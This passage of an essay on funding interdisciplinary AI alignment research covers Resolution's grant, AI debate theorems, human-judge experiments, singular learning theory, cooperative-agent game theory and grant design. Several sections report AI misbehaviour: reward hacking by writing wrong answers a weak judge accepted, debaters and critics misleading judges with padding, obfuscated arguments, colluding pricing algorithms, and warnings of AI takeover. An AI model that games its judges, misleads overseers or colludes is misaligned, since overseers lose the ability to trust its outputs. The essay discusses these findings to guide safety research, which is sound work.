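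One likely reason for the change is that some of the people behind the program left. In June 2026 the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of its alignment team joined with Timaeus, a small research nonprofit, to found Resolution. A month later, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to it. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling this its largest grant for technical AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The funding decision took six weeks.

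Resolution wants complexity theorists, learning theorists and game theorists to work together, many of them in one building in Berkeley. Its founders argue that groups in separate organizations might exchange ideas only every six months, which would allow very few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away. Cummings and Kiesler found that distance hurts teams more than differences of discipline do, which supports housing the researchers together. But each research director will have substantial autonomy, which could keep the groups separate, as happened in the Human Brain Project.

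| Program | Money | Participants | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants, 2015 | About $7 million | 37 teams | Review by a co-funder |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2021 | $15 million at the start | Grantees in computer science and social science | No outside evaluation known |
| PIBBSS, 2022 | Private grants | Early-career researchers from other fields | No outside evaluation known |
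| Alignment Project, 2025 | £27 million | 60 projects in 8 countries | Too early |
| Resolution, 2026 | $108 million, and up to $52 million more | Its own staff, planned at 40 to 80 | Too early |

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a program called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams in category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification (proving that software meets a specification), and "sociotechnical integration".

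### Debate and its theorems

In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question while a person decides who won. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, so that training systems to win would train them to be honest. The person needn't understand the whole question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large piece of software and the other attacks it. They narrow the argument down to one function, then one line, and finally to which version of a library is installed, a fact anyone can look up.

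The proposal came with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can get the right answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it took a very long time. But the proof assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the "obfuscated arguments problem", which arose in experiments with human debaters at OpenAI. A dishonest debater makes an argument that everyone knows contains an error, but nobody can find it. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater insists that it is, splits the smaller numbers above 1 into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of those claims must be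 false, but finding out which means factoring the number, which neither debater can do.

Later theorems address this problem in different ways. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out a complete argument and the other picks a single step for a person to check. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is, but the first debater must be able to write all of it out. The 2025 protocol avoids this requirement by having the second debater assign probabilities to claims. It works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't overturn its conclusion.

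*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, which is simpler. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. If her opponent, Bob, shows that the argument is too fragile, she loses. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities set by a formula, and they repeat the process on that claim. A person judges only the last claim.

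Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't support it. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding one of those, slightly better than 1 in 4. If she had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, his chance might have been 1 in 50, and the rules bar arguments like that, where a single wrong paper could make the claim false.

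The main theorem extends this to many levels. If Bob's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ at each of d levels, then a false answer loses with probability

$$P \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d}}$$

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer. Running the debate 293 times raises that chance to 99% and takes 293 human judgments. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 970,299 (99³). If Alice is honest and has a stable argument, she wins whatever Bob does.

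Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if all it can do with human judges is ask them questions. Any improvement would have to use knowledge of how people judge, so psychologists could contribute to the theory as well as the tests.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation with a million steps, the judge reads at most about 23 yes-or-no entries. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters.

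None of these main theorems relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), and many results about the difficulty of other problems lost their support. The debate theorems are mostly about how many questions a human judge is asked or how one debater's effort compares with the other's, and neither depends on how fast a computer can solve 3-SAT. The prime number example does assume that factoring is hard, but the refutation doesn't by itself make factoring easy.

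The theorems are pure complexity theory, so they aren't joint results. The obfuscated arguments problem is closer to one, because experiments with people exposed a gap that complexity theorists then spent years closing. OpenAI paid for the experiments. Google DeepMind and the UK institute employed most of the people who proved the 2023 and 2025 theorems, so the money was mainly salaries rather than grants for cross-disciplinary work. An early version of the 2025 paper had an error in its main theorem, which three university theorists from Austin and Berkeley found and fixed. They then worked on the simpler protocol.

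### Debate with human judges

Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell argued in their 2019 article *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that nobody knew whether people were good enough judges for debate to work. Two experiments from late 2026 provide mixed evidence on this.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people. The researchers, who include neuroscientists, wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies. In the main condition, people chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, a single AI argued for one answer, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

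The gain is real but less impressive than it looks. Those percentages represent a rise from 38 to 53 people out of 92. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the group started below chance, and some of the improvement could be a return to normal after an unlucky start. The final scores in the two conditions differ by nine points, but the groups are so small that this could easily be chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3%. Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant.

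Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasive tricks could sway people judging a debate in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 people read a debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick that psychologists and AI researchers have linked to bad judgment: padding, jargon, logical fallacies, or putting a strong claim first to influence how people judged the rest. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the right person.

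Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The 8.6 points are therefore closer to what a system might achieve if it had learned in training which tricks work than to the average effect of jargon. For safety, the trained system is the relevant case. The study was too small to show which of the four tricks mattered.

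Both experiments needed psychology and AI models, so they are small-scale joint results. But neither used the protocols from the theorems. Their debates consisted of a few short speeches and didn't break claims into a tree of smaller ones, so the theory and the experiments are still closer to multidisciplinary than interdisciplinary work.

### Singular learning theory

Timaeus, the other half of Resolution, came from pure mathematics. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post to apply singular learning theory to alignment. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations.

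The theory concerns models in which many different settings give the same behavior. In the tiny network, for example, weights of 0.5 and 0.4 give an output of 0.2, and so do weights of 0.25 and 0.8. Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, measures how much room there is around a solution, and a lower λ means a simpler solution with more room. If a network's error is w₁² + w₂², the settings with an error below ε fill a circle of area πε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller (λ = 1). If the error is only w₁², they fill a strip, which becomes only 10 times narrower (λ = ½).

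Watanabe showed that an ideal statistical learner with n examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where L is the average error. The first term grows much faster than the second, so the learner starts with a simple, rough solution and jumps to a complicated, accurate one when it has enough data:

| | Simple solution (L = 0.10, λ = 10) | Complicated solution (L = 0.05, λ = 30) | Preferred |
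|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 169 | 257 | Simple |
| 10,000 examples | 1,092 | 776 | Complicated |

Alignment researchers care about such jumps because a network might change what it is doing partway through training without any obvious sign. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million weights. The curve divided training into stages. In each stage the model learned something recognizable, such as which words commonly follow each other or, later, how to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text.

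This result needed both Watanabe's geometry and experiments on language models. It is harder to say what it added, because researchers at Anthropic had already found in 2022 that the last of those abilities forms in a sudden burst. They did so by looking at the ordinary error curve and the network's parts, without algebraic geometry. The theory may be able to find changes that don't show up in the error curve. But it describes an ideal learner that weighs all possible settings at once, while developers train networks by small successive corrections, and nobody has proved that the same trade-off governs both.

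Watanabe's and Murfet's universities paid for the early work, and private donors interested in AI safety paid for Timaeus from 2023. No cross-disciplinary program brought the two fields together. According to Resolution, the theory might show when to intervene in training but not what behavior to aim for, which would have to come from something like debate.

### Game theory for groups of AI agents

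AI agents increasingly deal with other agents, and agents that each behave well can still do harm as a group, for example by keeping prices high. The Cooperative AI Foundation helps fund a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies when agents can trust each other. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere showed that two programs can cooperate if each gets even a rough signal of how similar they are.

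Suppose two programs can each pay 1 to give the other 5. Both do better if both pay than if neither does, but each does better by not paying, whatever the other does. Before deciding, both see a score, which is the difference between their settings plus a random number from 0 to 1. Each pays if the score is no higher than its own setting. If both settings are 1, both always pay and earn 4. If one program lowers its setting to 0.9 to save money, the score rises by 0.1. That program now pays 80% of the time, but its partner pays only 90% of the time, so it earns 0.9 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.7. Lowering its setting makes the programs less alike, and it loses more from its partner paying less often than it saves. The method fails if the gift is worth less than twice its cost. Researchers also got neural networks to cooperate this way, after some preparatory training.

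The result combines game theory with machine learning, and the foundation was one of several funders. This makes it one of the few cross-disciplinary results for which a program designed to fund such work deserves some credit, though the work did not require a social scientist.

A 2024 study by Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues in Switzerland, Germany and the United States drew more on psychology. Five AI agents fished in a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish, and the remaining stock doubled every month. If each agent took 10 tons, the lake refilled completely, and if each took 20, it was empty. Most models of the time fished it out. They did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea the team took from research on how people make moral judgments. Newer models might not need the prompt.

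Economists have also produced relevant results without collaborators from other fields. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed that simple pricing programs using a textbook learning algorithm learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and to punish any program that undercut the others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on risks from groups of agents drew on dozens of authors and sorts the dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but a shared list of problems is multidisciplinary rather than interdisciplinary work.

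### Methods from inside AI companies

The most widely used alignment method, training on people's preferences between answers, came from a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. It turns choices into scores with the formula

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

where r is the score of each answer. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time. The formula comes from statisticians and psychologists who studied choice in the 1950s. The company researchers took it from the literature, without a joint grant or a psychologist on the team. This is the best example in alignment of what a funder gets by letting people read each other's papers.

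Google DeepMind has now tested debate as well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as judge. Without a debate, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a second player criticized each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the training used the correct answers.

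This worked only with a limit on the critic's length. Without one, in early runs, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time because the judge favored long texts, the same padding problem as in the detective stories. Another group, Wells and colleagues, trained debaters in a similar way and found that the critic learned to mislead the judge. Jonah Brown-Cohen, a member of the DeepMind team, is also the lead author of several of the debate theorems, so a company can evidently hire researchers from the other discipline instead of funding them.

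The companies' methods are used far more than those of outside researchers. Resolution's founders write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train the most advanced models, an admission that is believable because it covers their own earlier work. They also criticize the companies for narrowing most of their safety research to a few purely experimental approaches, though this criticism is also an argument for funding Resolution. Comparing methods by use isn't quite fair to outsiders, because the companies own the models and decide which ideas to try on them.

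## Dividing an alignment research budget

Suppose a foundation has $10 million for alignment research and wants to bring in people from other disciplines. It has to decide which problems need their expertise, what kind of team to support and for how long, who reviews the proposals, and what would count as success. The answers depend on what the field lacks and how much time it has, and alignment researchers disagree about both.

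### Which problems need a second discipline

A simple test of a proposed team is to ask each side what it lacks. Research on debate between AI systems passes this test. The complexity theorists' proofs rely on people answering small questions correctly, but the theorists have no measurements of how often people do. Psychologists can take those measurements but need the theorists to tell them which questions matter. A team that wants a philosopher "for a broader perspective" has not identified anything it lacks, and the philosopher will probably only add a separate chapter to the team's work.

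The funder should then ask whether the missing part is already published, as the formula behind preference training was. A joint grant makes more sense when the missing part is a skill, such as running experiments on people, or a theory that someone would need years to adapt.

The test would exclude some very good work if applied strictly. Machine learning researchers could not have said that they lacked computational mechanics before Adam Shai and Paul Riechers found a fractal inside a language model. A funder could keep a small reserve for proposals like theirs, in which researchers in one field predict something specific that those in the other have never looked for.

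### Engineers or ideas

Some people think alignment mainly lacks machine learning engineers and computing power. Most of the methods that developers use came from company teams that had plenty of both. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) supports this view with an economic model in which an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI, and safety research. In the model, if full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%.

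The model assumes that more computing power reliably produces more safety knowledge, which the other side doubts. It also describes budgets that only the companies control. Outside researchers work on a much smaller scale. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers them up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service.

The case for funding ideas has grown stronger as AI agents have learned to do engineers' work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects agents to design and run many alignment experiments, because the skills largely overlap with those needed to automate AI research. Deciding what the experiments should measure is harder to automate, since theoretical work gives no clear signal of progress. Good measures would therefore make all the automated experiments more valuable. Paul Christiano,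 one of the inventors of debate, thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

How to divide an alignment research budget depends heavily on how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models fairly well aligned but worries about future ones. His essay includes a chart by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, of how hard alignment might be, ranging from building a steam engine through the Apollo program to solving P versus NP. If alignment is like building a steam engine, engineers can fix faults as they appear, but if it is closer to P versus NP, adding engineers won't help much without a new idea.

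A foundation should probably favor new ideas over computing, because $10 million would add little to AI companies' computing budgets. Those ideas don't have to come from other disciplines. Outsiders are most clearly needed to measure how people judge AI systems and how those systems mislead them. Each grant should also cover an engineer and computing time, or the ideas will go untested.

### Person, pair, network or consortium

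Paying one person to learn a second field is the cheapest option. It suits doctoral students and postdocs better than established professors, who lose more by switching. If the missing skill takes years to learn, funding a pair of specialists is better, especially if they have already tried a small project together.

A network makes sense when nobody knows which pairs of researchers would work well together. CIFAR's neural network program cost about half a million dollars a year, so $10 million could support something similar for 20 years if other sources paid for the members' salaries and laboratories. The funder could then give grants to the pairs that form. A consortium is worth the effort of coordinating it only if its members will share the product, such as a large set of tests or recordings of people judging AI answers. The Human Brain Project also did its best work on shared tools.

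### How long and how large

The best-known evidence for long, patient grants comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with similar scientists who relied on NIH grants. Hughes, a private US funder, tolerates early failure and lets its investigators change direction, while the NIH grants came with short review cycles and fixed deliverables. The Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops and moved into new topics more often, which is consistent with taking more risks.

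The comparison can't separate the effect of time from that of money, because the institute also pays more. Its selectors may also have seen promise that a publication record doesn't show.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated time from money by asking 4,175 US professors about imaginary grants. Each professor got a random amount, from $100,000 to $2 million, and a random length, from two to ten years. The professors then chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make, from a list of five:

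- work faster
- take on riskier projects
- move into work less related to their current projects
- enlarge ongoing projects
- make their results more reliable

Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing work. By the survey's estimates, increasing a grant from $100,000 to $2 million would raise the share who chose to expand by about 8 percentage points and lower the share who chose new directions by about 5. The drop in new directions is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Funders usually consider differences of 15% to 30% in grant size or length, and the effects of those differences were only 1 or 2 points.

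The finding about size seems to contradict Myers's earlier estimate that moving scientists to a new topic takes a lot of money. Both can be true because the funder chose the topic in the earlier study, while the professors in the survey could spend the money on anything. A small unconditional grant may pay for a side project, but a funder who wants a professor to make alignment a main subject has to offer much more.

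Professors would also give up only about $57,000 of an average $782,000 grant to get one more year. Those with expensive laboratories and easy access to other funding cared most about money. Longer, smaller grants should therefore attract people whose research costs little and who struggle to raise funds, including many philosophers and theorists. Myers and Tham think grant design affects who applies more than what winners do. Their evidence is what the 3% of professors who answered the survey said they would do, and it leaves out doctoral students and postdocs.

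Economists also recommend paying grants in stages because this encourages researchers to use the money productively (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024, *Designing Scientific Grants*). Making the second payment depend on good results can conflict with tolerating failure. For a mixed team, a better condition after six months would be that each side can explain what it has learned from the other and what they will now do differently.

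### Who reviews

A panel of alignment researchers can tell whether a proposal addresses a real problem but may not know whether its psychology is sound. A funder could have a reviewer from each discipline check the part in their field, then let someone with no stake in either field decide, as a physician did for CIFAR's neural network program. Applicants could also name an alignment researcher who would use their result.

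Lightcone Commons, a new platform for philanthropists, lets donors defer to grant evaluators with strong track records. This saves donors time, but track records in alignment are hard to judge because few grants have had time to succeed or fail. Evaluators who trust the same people may also choose projects that depend on the same beliefs. Choosing among borderline proposals by lottery would reduce this overlap. Carnehl and colleagues discuss the benefits and pitfalls of such partial lotteries.

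### Forty small grants

The foundation could divide its $10 million into 40 grants of $250,000. If each project produces one paper with probability p of becoming a hit, and the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one hit is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{40}$$

The hit rates for the smallest and largest pivots, 7.4% and 2.2%, can serve as values for p. With p = 0.074, the chance of at least one hit in 40 is 1 − 0.926⁴⁰, or about 95%. With p = 0.022, it is about 59%.

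Now suppose all 40 projects depend on the assumption that what researchers learn from today's models will hold for much stronger ones, and this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project's hit rate is 14.8%, and if it is false, every project fails. The average hit rate is still 7.4%, but the chance of at least one hit falls to about 50%. The table shows what happens if the funder spreads the grants over several unrelated assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true.

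| The 40 projects | Average hit rate of 7.4% | Average hit rate of 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 95% | 59% |
| Four assumptions, 10 projects each | 87% | 55% |
| Two assumptions, 20 projects each | 73% | 51% |
| One shared assumption | 50% | 42% |

If all projects share one assumption, even 400 of them could not raise the chance of success above 50%. A funder therefore gains more by funding projects based on a second assumption than by adding projects based on the first.

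The hit rates are only illustrative. They describe published papers, while a grant may lead to ten papers or none. Researchers who make small pivots also differ from those who make large ones, so a funder can't raise the hit rate to 7.4% just by telling people to stay close to their previous work. A paper in the top 5% by citations may also do nothing for alignment.

Shared assumptions are a practical concern in this field. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, Buck Shlegeris argued that research on the inner workings of models had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because its researchers could have done more useful work instead. Shlegeris was replying to *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun 2026), which argues that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious work. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, sorted the projects of four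 training programs by theme to see what the field was betting on. Funders could sort their own grants by the assumptions that must hold for each to matter.

Small grants also take up time that the formula leaves out. Mike Lauer, who oversaw NIH's outside grants until 2025, argues in Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?* that giving out many small grants wastes everyone's time. He prefers block grants. If a funder accepts one proposal in ten, as NIH now does, 40 awards require 400 proposals. At two weeks each, that comes to about 15 years of work.

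### What counts as success

The foundation should write down its criteria before it sees any results. Citations are a poor criterion, partly because so few grants would produce hits. If 20 grants had a hit rate of 7.4% and another 20 had 2.2%, the expected totals would be 1.5 and 0.4 hits, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

A more useful plan would be to give some of the grants to single-discipline teams working on the same problems. Readers who don't know which team wrote which report could judge how far each team got and whether its report contains a joint result. The criteria should also reward well-documented failures, such as the debate experiments that exposed the obfuscated arguments problem.

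Such comparisons needn't cost much. The Sloan Foundation (2026) gave Myers $391,680, less than 4% of this imaginary budget, to study how science should allocate money and credit as AI use grows.

### Three years or ten

Sloan funded cognitive science for about a decade. The ImageNet result came eight years after CIFAR approved its neural network program, and the people involved had been working on the subject for much longer. A doctoral student who enters alignment research in 2027 will probably finish after 2030.

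Christiano thinks the field may not have that long. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" and put the odds at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. Days later, Christiano told Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. On this view, a new degree program is close to useless, and the money should go to people who can produce something within months.

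These are one expert's judgments, and nobody can check them in advance. They also describe a world in which nobody slows down. Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, debated whether money does more good in alignment research or in efforts to slow AI, and their positions ended much closer together. The two uses partly support each other, since slowing AI would give long-term research time to produce results.

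A funder can choose between grants with only a rough forecast. Suppose a fellowship would do 10 units of good if the field has another decade and none otherwise, while a six-month project by an existing pair would do 4 units either way. The fellowship is better if the chance of another decade is above 40%. Going by Christiano's numbers, the chance seems lower than that at full speed, while someone who expects governments to step in might put it higher. Since the best short projects will run out before the weaker ones, most funders should probably support some of each.

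The short projects should prepare for a future in which AI systems may do most alignment research, as Christiano hopes they will. People would then have to decide whether to trust that research. A psychologist and an engineer could start measuring now how often experts miss an error planted in an AI-written safety argument.

Long-term work also faces a financial risk. Many AI safety donors own shares in AI companies, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of money depends on two stock market listings. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person replied with an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and guessed that the true figure was higher. Such a crash would probably slow AI and give the field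 more time, but it would also make the field's donors poorer. A foundation that wants to support ten-year projects should therefore not keep the money for them in AI shares.
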